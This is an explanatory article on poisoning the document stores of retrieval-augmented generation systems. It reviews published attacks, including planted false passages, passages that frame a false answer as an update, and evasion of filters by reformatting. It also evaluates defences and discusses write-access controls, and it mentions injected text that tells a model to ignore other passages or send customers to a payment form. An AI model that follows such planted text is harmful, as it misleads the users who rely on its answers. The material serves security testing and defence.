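# Poisoning of RAG Document Stores: Testing Who Can Write and Checking What Goes In

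## How retrieval-augmented generation works and where poisoning enters

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way to answer questions with a language model and a collection of documents. Software searches the collection for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages and what it learned in training. Companies use RAG for customer support and to search their own files, because a model's training data stops at some date and seldom includes a company's private documents. Barlow (2026), in *RAG and ruin*, describes the benefit as a lower risk of invented answers, though some risk remains.

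Because a RAG system's answers depend on the passages it retrieves, a person who can change the documents can change the answers that other people get. RAG poisoning means adding or altering content in the collection so that the system gives answers or takes actions the attacker wants. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a review of 135 studies, that an attacker can do this with only write access to something the system will later read, without touching the model or the user's question.

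### From a wiki page to an answer

In a hypothetical example, the staff of an audio equipment shop keep a wiki, and a chatbot uses it to answer customers' questions. One page gives the refund policy: customers may return headphones within 30 days, the shop refunds the original card, and the customer prints a return label from the website.

The wiki is a source repository, where the original documents are stored. A mailbox, a shared drive or a ticket system can also serve as one. Every night a connector, a software account with permission to read the wiki, fetches the pages that changed that day. The ingestion process then starts with text extraction, which strips out menus and layout and keeps the words. The extractor may also keep words that no human reader sees, such as white letters on a white background. Xu and colleagues list a toolkit, PhantomText, that hides its payload at this loading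 stage.

Next the ingestion process cuts the text into chunks, short passages that each cover one subject. The refund page yields three chunks, on the time limit, the repayment and the label. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so passages on similar subjects get similar lists. These lists are long, for example 768 numbers per passage in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題* (Eric, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese developer site. The ingestion process then writes the chunks and their embeddings to the index, often a vector database, along with details such as the page's title and date. The source repositories and the index together form the retrieval store.

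The index holds copies of documents, so it goes out of date when the originals change. If someone corrects the wiki at noon, the chatbot keeps answering from last night's chunks until ingestion runs again. Eric saw this in an earlier experiment, in which the model kept receiving text from a contaminated document that had been withdrawn, until someone rebuilt the collection.

Now a customer asks how long she has to send back her headphones. The system runs her question through the same embedding model and compares the result with the chunks in the index. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

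cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ × ‖c‖)

Here q is the question's embedding and c is the chunk's. Each embedding is a list of numbers, and q · c is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The length ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of q's numbers. The score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system returns the k chunks with the highest scores, where k is a small number the designers choose.

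Lists of three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question is q = (2, 1, 2), which has Euclidean length 3, and the index holds four chunks.

| Chunk | Embedding c | ‖c‖ | q · c | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit for returns | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 8 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Repayment to the card | (2, −1, 2) | 3 | 7 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| Return labels | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 6 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
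| Shop opening hours | (0, 3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3/9 = 0.33 |

With k = 2, the system picks the chunks on the time limit and the repayment and puts them into the prompt with the question. The model replies that the customer has 30 days and that the money goes back to her card. Many systems add a second ranking step between the search and the prompt. Xu and colleagues divide the process into six stages: sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, prompt assembly, generation, and the final response.

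### Where the poison goes in

Suppose somebody adds a wiki page with a false time limit for headphone returns, and its one chunk gets the embedding (6, 2, 3). This embedding has length 7 and its dot product with q is 20, so the chunk's score is 20/21, or about 0.95. The false chunk ranks first and pushes the repayment chunk out of the top two. The model then receives two passages that contradict each other about the time limit, and we would need an experiment to find out which one the model follows.

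The formula doesn't measure truth, authorship or permission. A high score means only that a passage resembles the question, and an attacker can get one by writing about the question's subject in the question's own words. The scoring also limits the attacker, because if the false chunk had scored 0.5, it would have stayed in the index without affecting this customer's answer.

Eric (2026), in *RAG 架構的攻擊面全解*, compared fifteen runs: five with clean documents, five with a malicious document in the collection that the search did not select, and five in which the search selected it. In all of the last five, the attack text reached the model, but the model carried on with its normal task. Fifteen runs on a minimal system without embeddings are far too few to estimate how often attacks succeed, but they show that a tester has to check separately whether a text is in the store, whether the search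 returns it and whether it changes the answer.

An attacker might instead bypass the wiki by feeding a false file straight to the ingestion process or writing a false chunk directly into the index. Writing directly to the index makes the attack harder to investigate, because the wiki and its page history look clean while the chatbot gives the wrong answer.

Researchers have studied poisoning much more than how to protect the document store from it. Of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 are mainly about planting content before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defence studies they reviewed are mainly about protecting the documents themselves, for instance by recording provenance (where a document came from, who changed it and when). These figures count papers that experts selected from a larger pool, so they don't measure how often real attackers use each method.

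### Who reads and who writes

Five identities take part in the shop's system, and each needs different rights.

| Identity | In the shop | Needs to read | Needs to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user | A customer at the chatbot | Answers from public pages | Nothing in the store |
| Document author | A support employee | Her team's wiki pages | The same pages |
| Connector | The account that fetches wiki pages | All pages intended for the chatbot | Nothing |
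| Ingestion process | The program that extracts, cuts and embeds text | Whatever the connector delivers | Chunks in the index |
| Index administrator | The engineer who runs the vector database | The index and its settings | The index, including deletion and rebuilding |

Real systems often differ from such a table. Once the shop adds support tickets to the index, customers can write to it. A connector meant only to fetch pages can also edit all of them if it runs under an administrator's account.

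Access to a document depends on two checks. Authentication establishes who is making the request, for example with a password or a cryptographic key. Authorization then determines whether that identity may carry out the operation. A system can correctly identify a customer and still wrongly let her edit the refund policy.

Administrators usually grant permissions through roles and access lists. A role, such as reader, editor or administrator, gives the same set of permissions to everyone who does a certain job. An access list names the identities or roles that may read, change or delete a single document or collection. The shop might make every employee an editor and then use an access list to reserve the refund page for the support team.

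Vertical privilege depends on rank. An administrator is allowed to do more than an editor, and an editor more than a reader. A vertical gap exists when an account can perform an operation reserved for a higher role, such as when a customer's account can upload files to the index.

A horizontal privilege gap exists where one account can reach what belongs to another account of the same rank. For example, two editors hold the same role, but each should change only her own team's pages. The same applies to tenants, the separate customer organisations that one system serves.

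RAG makes both harder to enforce, because the wiki's access lists don't cover the copied chunks in the index. Those chunks are restricted only if the ingestion process copies the lists too and the search applies them. To control reading, *Runtime conventional security threats*, part of the AI security guide from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, recommends applying the user's own access rights at retrieval, so that a question from one department never draws on documents closed to that department. In the order Eric describes, the system first excludes every chunk the user may not read, then ranks the rest by similarity. A system that searches the whole shared index first and deletes other tenants' results afterwards can break the separation between tenants.

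Read controls help only a little against poisoning. They limit how far a false chunk spreads, but it can still reach everyone allowed to read the page that contains it. Write controls help more. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends an access check on every read from the vector database and every write to it.

### Training data, hidden instructions and false facts

RAG poisoning differs from training-data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from, which changes the model's parameters. Undoing this may require expensive retraining on clean data. RAG poisoning leaves the parameters unchanged. It takes effect once the poisoned text is in the index and a search returns it. It can then affect every user whose question retrieves the poisoned chunk, until defenders remove every copy.

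RAG poisoning overlaps with indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Text counts as RAG poisoning because of where the attacker puts it, whether or not it contains an instruction, so a single document can be an example of both. If an attacker changes 30 days to another number on the refund page, the page contains a false fact but no instruction. If the attacker also adds a sentence that tells the model to send customers to an outside payment form or to disregard every other passage, the page contains an injection too. If the model reads an email with a hidden instruction once and nobody stores the email, that is an injection but not RAG poisoning.

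A filter that looks for commands will miss a wrong number in an otherwise ordinary policy page. Xu and colleagues observe that injection detectors and better-aligned models can reduce the harm once a text has reached the model, but that neither prevents the documents from being poisoned. They also describe a trend toward attacks that use fluent text matching the rest of the collection, which makes filters for odd-looking passages less useful.

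OWASP separates the cases by how long the manipulation lasts. Hostile content that exists only in the current session is usually a prompt-injection problem. Hostile content written to a vector store or an agent's long-term memory comes back in later sessions, and as OWASP puts it, "a compromised write is a future read attack." In its example, an adversary sends a support request containing a made-up return policy, an AI agent saves a summary of it in a shared store, and other agents repeat the policy to customers until somebody finds and removes the entry. The adversary has no account on the store, but the agent writes the entry using its own permissions.

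### How OWASP classifies the problem

OWASP publishes a ranked list of ten risks in applications built on language models. RAG poisoning falls under two entries in the current edition, which OWASP (2026) published on August 3, 2026.

The fifth entry, LLM05:2026, is Data and Model Poisoning. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* reproduces its definition, which covers attacks and failures where "an adversary (or unsafe process) manipulates data or model artifacts." The words in brackets extend the definition to accidents, such as an extraction fault that turns 30 days into 3. OWASP's entry in the 2025 edition, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, named embedding data as well as pre-training and fine-tuning data.

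The ninth entry in the OWASP LLM Top 10, LLM09:2026, is Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. According to an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP, these weaknesses can let attackers poison retrieval results, extract information or exploit poor separation between data sets. The entry therefore covers leaks between tenants as well as poisoning. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the entry's scope has not changed since the 2025 edition.

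If the poisoned document contains an instruction, the first entry, Prompt Injection, also applies. The 2026 text, quoted in NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), describes an attacker who plants text in a "low-privilege but trusted channel" such as an issue tracker or a support ticket. Another user's model then reads the text and acts with rights the attacker lacks. The effect resembles a vertical gap, except that the attacker's own account never exceeds its permissions.

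Both poisoning entries dropped one place from the 2025 list, but this change means little. According to Invicti, three-quarters of the ranking comes from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents. Vectra AI checked several large industry surveys for a figure on how often data poisoning happens and found none.

The *AI Exchange*, OWASP's longer guide to AI security, uses a more specific term for the problem, "augmentation data manipulation". Augmentation data is whatever a system adds to the model's input, including retrieved documents, standing instructions and an agent's memory. OWASP classes its manipulation as a conventional security threat because the attack is an ordinary breach of stored or moving data, and only the effect on the model's behaviour is specific to AI. This classification suggests ordinary defences, such as those OWASP lists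 for agent memory, which include restricting which agents and sessions may write to each part of the store and recording the source, writer and time of every write.

MITRE ATLAS is a widely used catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Vectra AI's table of the July 2026 version lists two countermeasures under the entry "RAG Poisoning", guardrails on the model and red-teaming (testing by simulated attack). The table includes control of access to stored data as a countermeasure to training-data poisoning but not to RAG poisoning, so a defender who worked from it alone could overlook write permissions. OWASP gives write permissions more weight, arguing that it remains difficult to tell legitimate updates from poisoned ones at scale, and that limits on who may write contain the damage even when detection fails.

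## What a poisoned document does to answers, and how well later defences stop it

For a poisoned passage to change an answer, the search has to return it and the model has to follow it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The false headphone chunk met the retrieval condition, but the model might still have ignored it. The chance of a false answer is the product of the two:

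P(false answer) = P(retrieved) × P(false answer | retrieved)

The last factor is the share of cases in which the model gives the attacker's answer when the passage is in its context. The formula holds as long as the model never gives that answer without the passage. Any defence that acts after ingestion has to lower one of these two factors.

Zou and colleagues showed that a poisoned passage must both be retrieved and lead the model to the attacker's answer. On Natural Questions, a set of search questions with answers in Wikipedia, they planted passages that only resembled the question. The search returned all of them, but the system gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of the questions. Passages that only stated the false claim reached the model about half the time and succeeded on 69% of the questions. Passages written to do both succeeded on 97%. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts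 from more than one article, passages that only stated the false claim did as well as any others, because the search returned them 99% of the time. An attacker may therefore need only a plainly written false document on the right subject.

### PoisonedRAG, the founding experiment

The PoisonedRAG experiment used three public collections: Natural Questions (2,681,468 passages), HotpotQA (5,233,329 passages) and MS MARCO (8,841,823 passages drawn from web pages). From each, Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions with short factual answers and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They added five poisoned passages per question to the collection. The simulated attacker could not read the collection or query the search engine or the model. For each question the system retrieved five passages, and the attack counted as a success if the model's reply contained the wrong answer.

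With Google's PaLM 2, the attack success rate was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. Without the attack, the same system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly. With seven other models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, success rates ranged from 88% to 98%. Checking by hand lowered GPT-4's figure on Natural Questions from 97% to 92%, so the automatic count slightly overstated the attack's success. The size of the collection hardly mattered. In a Wikipedia copy of 21 million passages, five planted passages still succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions targets.

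These models are old, all dating from 2023 or earlier. The design also made the generation condition easy to meet. The attacker planted five passages and the prompt had room for five, so the model usually saw only the attacker's text. The 97% result is therefore weak evidence of how a model chooses between a true passage and a false one. When Zou and colleagues had the system retrieve 50 passages, about a tenth of them planted, the attack still succeeded in 41% of cases.

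They also tried some simple countermeasures. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%, since a reworded question has nearly the same meaning and so nearly the same embedding. Deleting exact duplicates changed nothing, because the attacker's language model had worded every passage differently.

### One document instead of five

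An attacker who can edit a page only once cannot plant five passages. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) limited PoisonedRAG to one passage per question in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, its success rate on Natural Questions fell to between 52% and 69%, depending on the model.

Their own attack, CorruptRAG, does better, also with a single passage. It presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current. One version follows a fixed template, and the other uses a language model to rewrite the template as ordinary prose. Across three datasets and four OpenAI models, they succeeded on 84% to 98% of the questions. On the two newest models, the success rates were 84% to 89% for GPT-4o and 92% to 98% for GPT-4o-mini.

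This approach is hard to counter in principle because RAG exists to correct a model's stale knowledge. A company wants its chatbot to use a page saying that last year's refund period no longer applies. A model that ignored every such page would be safe from CorruptRAG, but it would also keep giving customers the old refund period.

Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a different single-document attack, AuthChain, in *One Shot Dominance*. The poisoned document covers every element of a complicated question and the links between them, so it answers the whole question, while each genuine passage answers only part. It also claims a recent date and the backing of a suitable institution. The researchers tested six models, the newest being GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3-0324, and found average success rates of 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. Rewording the questions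 made almost no difference, but putting three rounds of related conversation before the question reduced success against GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA from 90% to 61%, perhaps because the conversation already contained evidence for the right answer.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) extends the idea of an update into a story. A language model writes a document that acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and cites several authorities that supposedly agree on the new one. The attack's success rate was 86% to 91% on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO.

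The evidence for ToxicRAG is weaker than those numbers suggest. The four target models have only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the newest is Qwen3-4B. The index for Natural Questions held only 115 to 127 genuine passages instead of 2.7 million. Each figure comes from one run, and a later run with the same settings gave a rate of 71% for Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, compared with 88% in the main table. Lu and colleagues tested no defences. Their results are still useful to testers because they show that how a passage is written can matter more than where it ranks, provided it ranks high enough to be retrieved. A planted document ranked first in search for 47% of questions under ToxicRAG and 90% under PoisonedRAG, yet ToxicRAG succeeded far more often.

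| Attack | Planted per question | Newest model tested | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | GPT-4 | 97% | 93% | 92% |
| CorruptRAG (template) | 1 | GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 98% | 92% |
| AuthChain | 1 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 80% | 87% | 83% |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | Qwen3-4B | 91% | 78% | 62% |

In all four experiments the attacker knew the question in advance, although AuthChain still worked when the question was reworded. All four also assumed that the attacker could already write to the collection, which is the hard part in a private company store. Chang and colleagues say they did not examine private stores with strict access controls.

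### Pages that anyone can edit

Some systems read pages that the public can write to. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies agents that answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. An attacker cannot predict the searches, but for many subjects the same few forum threads and videos turn up however the user words the question. In one group of 11 product-comparison questions, an agent retrieved the same YouTube video every time.

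The experiment covered 176 questions in 11 topic groups and three open systems, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The researchers used software to intercept and edit the search results instead of posting anything online. Whenever the chosen page came up, the software added about 13 words to its snippet in praise of an invented product or business.

| System | Runs in which the page came up | Reports naming the invention, all runs | Reports naming it when the page came up |
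|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The second column of figures is the product of the other two, as in the formula above. The abstract's range of 38% to 51% covers only runs in which the search engine returned the altered page, so 22% to 37% is a better estimate of what an attacker could expect on these topics. Longer texts placed at the end of three whole Reddit threads per topic made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the invention still appeared in 18% to 31% of reports.

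The subject made a large difference. Once the altered page had come up, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. The researchers suspect that the model was more sceptical of an unknown coin. In another test, with 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM named a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports. The test came after moderators of a supplements forum said people were already posting text there to sway AI answers.

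The researchers could only count citations for commercial agents, because a real attack would have required putting false text on the live web. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's product. Gemini is therefore more exposed, but these percentages don't measure how often an attack would succeed against either product.

Excluding user-written sites stops this attack but also loses what those sites contribute. When the researchers blocked eight such sites for Co-STORM, it used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5, and an automatic quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that the score mostly reflects the model's writing and may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience. The audio shop could do the equivalent by leaving support tickets out of the index.

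None of these attacks was tested on a model released in 2026, so the published rates don't measure how often the newest models would follow a planted passage. But one document can be enough to change an answer, and several generations of models were vulnerable.

### Filters for odd-looking passages

The simplest defence after retrieval is to discard passages that look wrong. The usual measure is perplexity, which captures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n words (in practice, word fragments),

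perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i after reading the words before it. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The filter assumes that poisoned text has higher perplexity than genuine text. This was reasonable for early attacks, which searched by computer for strings of characters that would score well and often produced gibberish.

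Perplexity filtering fails when a language model writes the poison. Zou and colleagues found that any threshold that caught most of their planted passages also flagged a large share of the genuine ones. The filter's AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one, and random guessing gives 0.5. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) puts the AUC in that experiment at 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS MARCO, so the planted passages usually looked more normal than the genuine ones.

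Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov saw the same reversal when they compared 300 altered forum snippets with 300 genuine ones. Forum users write with slang and typos, and the planted text was smoother. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would have removed genuine snippets and kept planted ones. Removing low-perplexity text instead would not help much, because the best of three detectors ranked only about 68% of pairs correctly, and a company that discarded fluent text would lose its best-written pages. In these tests, ordinary machine-written prose was enough to defeat the filter, without any tuning against it.

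Asking a language model to spot malicious passages works when the passages contain a command. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that such a detector caught 95% of passages containing an explicit instruction but only 10% of CorruptRAG's. It also wrongly flagged 20% of clean passages in the CorruptRAG test. The detector would also miss a false refund period, because it doesn't have the shop's actual policy to check it against.

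RAGuard retrieves more passages than it needs and then filters them by perplexity and similarity. The wider search makes it less likely that planted text fills the whole prompt, but the filter still works only if the planted text stands out on those measures. Xu and colleagues note that few defences have been tested against attackers who knew about them. They name RobustRAG and RAGShield, but not RAGuard, as the notable exceptions. RAGShield checks numerical claims across sources and over time, so it is better suited than a fluency test to detecting a changed refund period, as long as there is another source or an earlier version to compare.

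### Agreement between passages

RobustRAG has the model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately, then combines the answers. A persuasive passage can corrupt only the answer based on it, because the model never reads it alongside the others.

A plain vote shows what this requires. Suppose c of the retrieved passages support the right answer and an attacker gets a passages into the results. The newcomers may push out up to a of the supporting ones, so the right answer keeps at least c − a votes and the false answer gets a, if no genuine passage happens to repeat the falsehood. The right answer wins for certain if

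c − a > a, that is, c > 2a

To resist one poisoned passage, the system therefore needs three genuine passages that agree. Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked 50 Natural Questions items and found that most had fewer than three truly relevant passages among the top five. A company wiki may have even fewer. If only one page states the refund policy, a vote between that page and a false one is a tie.

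RobustRAG's actual method of combining answers is more elaborate, but it also needs genuine evidence to outweigh malicious evidence. It offers certified accuracy, the share of questions it provably answers correctly whatever the attacker writes, up to a fixed number of corrupted passages. Xu and colleagues report certified accuracy of 69% to 71% on RQA-MC, a multiple-choice question set, and 31% to 38% on RQA, the open-answer version. The guarantee holds even if attackers know the defence, but not if they plant more passages than the limit.

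Reading passages separately also lowers accuracy, because some questions need two passages together. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, re-tested RobustRAG in a simplified version. With majority aggregation and under attack, it answered 63% of Natural Questions items correctly, against 76% for an undefended system that was not under attack. On HotpotQA, the figures were 5% and 74%. Smaller re-runs of 30 questions each gave 53% in the same HotpotQA setting and 67% with a better-tuned threshold, which had an attack success rate of 3%, so the 5% should not count as typical. The method needed 31 to 36 model calls per question.

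A model given all the passages at once doesn't reliably follow the majority, and a false document that looks authoritative can outweigh three correct ones. Chang and colleagues tested this with 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory, mixing one part altered documents with three parts correct ones. GPT-4o gave the false answer in 2.5% of cases when the altered documents were plain, and in 46.1% when they carried AuthChain's signs of authority.

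### Layered schemes

Munir and colleagues built TRIS on the reasoning that several checks in a row might cover one another's gaps. It sits between the search and the model and applies up to three checks to 50 retrieved passages. One check groups the passages with a second embedding model and keeps the largest group. Another discards passages whose opening copies the question. The third, which is optional, uses a language model to judge whether each passage contradicts what the model learned in training.

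| Dataset | Attack success, undefended | With TRIS | Correct answers under attack, with TRIS | Correct answers, no attack and no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 74% | 76% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 58% | 74% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 76% | 82% |

The gap between the last two columns (2, 16 and 6 points) combines the harm TRIS does to good passages with the harm from poison it missed, so it is only a rough guide to how much the defence would hurt answers when there is no attack. The model throughout was GPT-3.5-turbo, and the attack was PoisonedRAG with five passages per question.

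Most of the improvement comes from the check for copied questions, which alone cut attack success on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. The check relies on one published attack's practice of copying the question into the planted passages, which an attacker can stop doing with almost no downside. When Munir and colleagues reworded the planted passages, the search still returned nearly all of them, the copy check caught almost none, and attack success with the two faster checks rose to 32%. Adding the language-model check lowered attack success to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. Munir and colleagues did not test attackers who also knew which second embedding model TRIS used or what its thresholds were.

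The check against the model's own beliefs can't catch false claims about facts the model never saw in training, which is a problem for private stores. A model can recognise a false claim about a famous film, but not one about an audio shop's refund period. Munir and colleagues tried ten questions about events after the model's training ended. The check gave no verdict on any of them and let every passage through, though the two checks that need less computation still removed the planted ones. TRIS also needs many passages to compare. When the system retrieved only five, attacks still succeeded between 85% and 93% of the time.

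TriShieldRAG screens each document at ingestion, re-ranks search results by trust, then sends the question to three language models from different vendors and accepts an answer they agree on. When Mohanty and colleagues tested it on the full Natural Questions collection with the original PoisonedRAG passages, attack success fell from 79% to 1%.

Then they let the attacker adapt. By changing only the documents' formatting, the attacker got all 500 test documents past the screening. The other two checks added no protection, and attacks succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions (56% with no defence) and 85% on HotpotQA (86% with no defence).

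The scheme failed because all three models read the same retrieved passages, so poison that misled one tended to mislead the others too. Agreement between them reached 0.96 while attack success approached 99%, so a high agreement score would have falsely reassured an operator. Mohanty and colleagues had expected the scheme to hold as long as poison made up less than half of the retrieved passages, but the measured limit on Natural Questions was 21%, about one passage in five. A single poisoned passage among five still succeeded in 13% of cases. They contrast the scheme with RobustRAG, which reads passages separately, and conclude that independence comes from this isolation rather than from using models from different vendors.

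TRIS and TriShieldRAG both looked nearly perfect against an attack that wasn't designed to evade them. TRIS lost part of its protection against an attacker who knew its general design, and TriShieldRAG lost all of it. A tester should give little weight to a defence's initial results until somebody has tried to evade the defence.

### Changing what the final model reads

Some defences leave the passages alone and change how the model handles them. InstructRAG has the model write out which passages support an answer and why. Astute RAG has it compare the passages with its own knowledge and reconcile the differences. Both assume that the model can tell good evidence from bad when it examines the passages explicitly.

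Chang and colleagues ran AuthChain against both defences. With GPT-4o, the single planted document succeeded on 23% to 40% of questions, compared with 81% to 88% without a defence. Under these defences, poisoning reduced correct answers from 78–87% to 52–71%. Attack success was lower with DeepSeek-V3-0324, at 11% to 36%. AuthChain is not designed to evade either defence, so these results apply to an attacker who is unaware of them. The remaining successes make sense because a document with a complete chain of reasoning and an official-sounding source is what a model would pick when asked for supporting evidence.

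Cordon-MAS keeps retrieved text away from the model that writes the answer. As Mohanty and colleagues describe it, one agent converts the documents into structured records of their claims, a second compares the claims across sources, and only claims that pass this comparison reach the writing model. This process should remove persuasive style and hidden instructions, but it requires three or four model calls in sequence for every question.

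The separation works well against instructions hidden in documents but less well against a plain false fact. A wrong refund period is still wrong after it is converted into a record, so the system has to catch it by comparing sources. Like voting, this comparison is weak when the store holds each fact only once. The agent that extracts the claims also still has to read the hostile text. Mohanty and colleagues point out that nobody has tested Cordon-MAS and TriShieldRAG against each other's attacks, so there is no common measure of which helps more.

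### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

Attacks and defences cannot be sorted by their percentages, as results from three papers show. All three ran some of the same attacks on Natural Questions, with one planted passage per question.

| Attack | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Chang and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 52–69% | 44–67% | 30–46% |
| CorruptRAG (template) | 89–97% | not tested | 47–58% |
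| AuthChain | not tested | 74–81% | 80–83% |

CorruptRAG does better than AuthChain when each attack's result comes from its own paper, but clearly worse in the one paper that tested both. The papers used different target models, search software, index sizes and definitions of success. Chang and colleagues checked whether the attacker's answer appeared as a string in the reply. Lu and colleagues had a language model judge whether the reply adopted that answer, and excluded cases in which the system had already given it before the attack. They also could not guarantee that every attack in their comparison was tested on the same questions.

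Defence papers also report different attack success rates before any defence is applied. Without a defence, PoisonedRAG with five passages on Natural Questions succeeded in 97% of cases for Zou and colleagues, 79% for Mohanty and colleagues and 67% for Munir and colleagues. We therefore can't tell which defence is stronger by comparing a fall from 67% to 3% with a fall from 79% to 1%. Small samples make the comparison even less reliable. With 100 questions and a true success rate of 80%, chance moves the measured rate by up to about 8 points either way in 95% of runs. With 30 questions, a single answer changes the result by 3.3 points.

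Sometimes the numbers measure different kinds of things. Xu and colleagues list PoisonedRAG's 97% alongside Topic-FlipRAG's 0.49 and RobustRAG's certified accuracy. Topic-FlipRAG is an attack that shifts the stance of answers across a whole topic and is scored on its own scale, while certified accuracy is a worst-case guarantee. Xu and colleagues recommend that every paper report the attacker's knowledge and budget, the system under attack, whether the attacker knew the defence, and how much the defence lowers accuracy and how much time it adds. A team that wants a figure for its own system has to measure it on that system.

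Their survey also found a mismatch between what attack studies target and what defence studies cover. Of the 64 attack studies, 31 target questions the attacker doesn't know in advance, or records the attacker has yet to discover. Only 2 of the 56 defence studies and 1 of the 15 evaluation studies cover such attacks. Both of those defences protect confidential data, so none of the 56 mainly addresses a planted document that tilts answers to a range of future questions.

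The gap between attacks and defences is widest at the document store, with 42 attacks and 4 defences. Of the other 52 defences, 12 work on the search, 21 on the passages after retrieval and 19 on keeping private data from leaking. Of the four for the document store, D-RAG controls who may contribute and records where documents came from, and Proof-Carrying Answers cryptographically ties each answer to evidence of known origin. The other two, RAGForensics and *Who Taught the Lie?*, trace a false answer back to the passage that caused it, so they help with the clean-up after a user has received the answer rather than block the attack.

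## How attackers get write access to the documents

PoisonedRAG and its successors assume that the attacker can put text into the collection. In practice, a system such as a mail server, a wiki, an upload page or the vector database itself must first accept that text. The routes fall into three classes, depending on who is writing. In the first, the writer has permission but the organisation has no reason to trust them, as when a stranger emails a company. In the second, the writer exceeds the rights the organisation meant to give them. In the third, the writer bypasses the source repository and writes directly to the index, or takes over a machine account that connects the repository to the index.

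| Class of writer | Route | What the attacker writes | What accepts it | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted but untrusted | Email or support ticket | A message | The mail or ticket system | Whether a stranger's text may shape answers to other people |
| | Shared document | A file shared with the victim | The shared drive | Whether the victim's assistant should rely on this sender |
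| | Open wiki or public web page | An edit, comment or post | The website | Whether anyone has confirmed the content |
| Exceeds their rights | Over-shared folder | An edit to a file | The shared drive | Whether this account needs to edit |
| | Upload or edit function | A request sent straight to the server | The application's server | Whether the caller's role allows the operation |
| | Stolen account | An edit in an employee's name | The wiki or drive | Whether the person logged in is the employee |
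| Bypasses the source | Exposed vector database | Chunks | The database | Any login at all |
| | Leaked key | Chunks | The database | Whether the key's holder is the ingestion process |
| | Over-privileged connector | Edits to the originals | The source repository | Whether a connector needs to write |

### Permitted writers whom nobody should trust

Anyone is allowed to email a support mailbox. If a connector copies those emails into the index a RAG system uses to answer other people's questions, an attacker can add text to the index by sending an email. The mail server may filter spam, but no later step checks whether the sender is authorized to state company policy.

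NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to test them before they go into production, has assessed dozens of applications. It ranks insecure permissions on RAG stores among its three most significant findings, and it commonly sees stores with broad write access. The team gives the example of an assistant that searches a user's mailbox. Anyone who knows about the assistant can email the user and have the message's text retrieved. An attacker can target one person this way, which makes the attack extremely hard to detect. The team says this weakness is often an early step in a longer attack that ends with false answers on one topic or the theft of the user's documents. NVIDIA doesn't report how many applications had the weakness, so the claim that it is common rests on the testers' judgement.

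PUPUWEB's *How did Microsoft Copilot accidentally share private emails with third parties* describes EchoLeak, a flaw discovered in January 2025. Researchers showed that an attacker could extract emails, Teams conversations and SharePoint files from Microsoft 365 by sending one email, without any action by the recipient. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers that May. The attack was designed to steal data rather than plant false answers, but the attacker's text came in by the same route.

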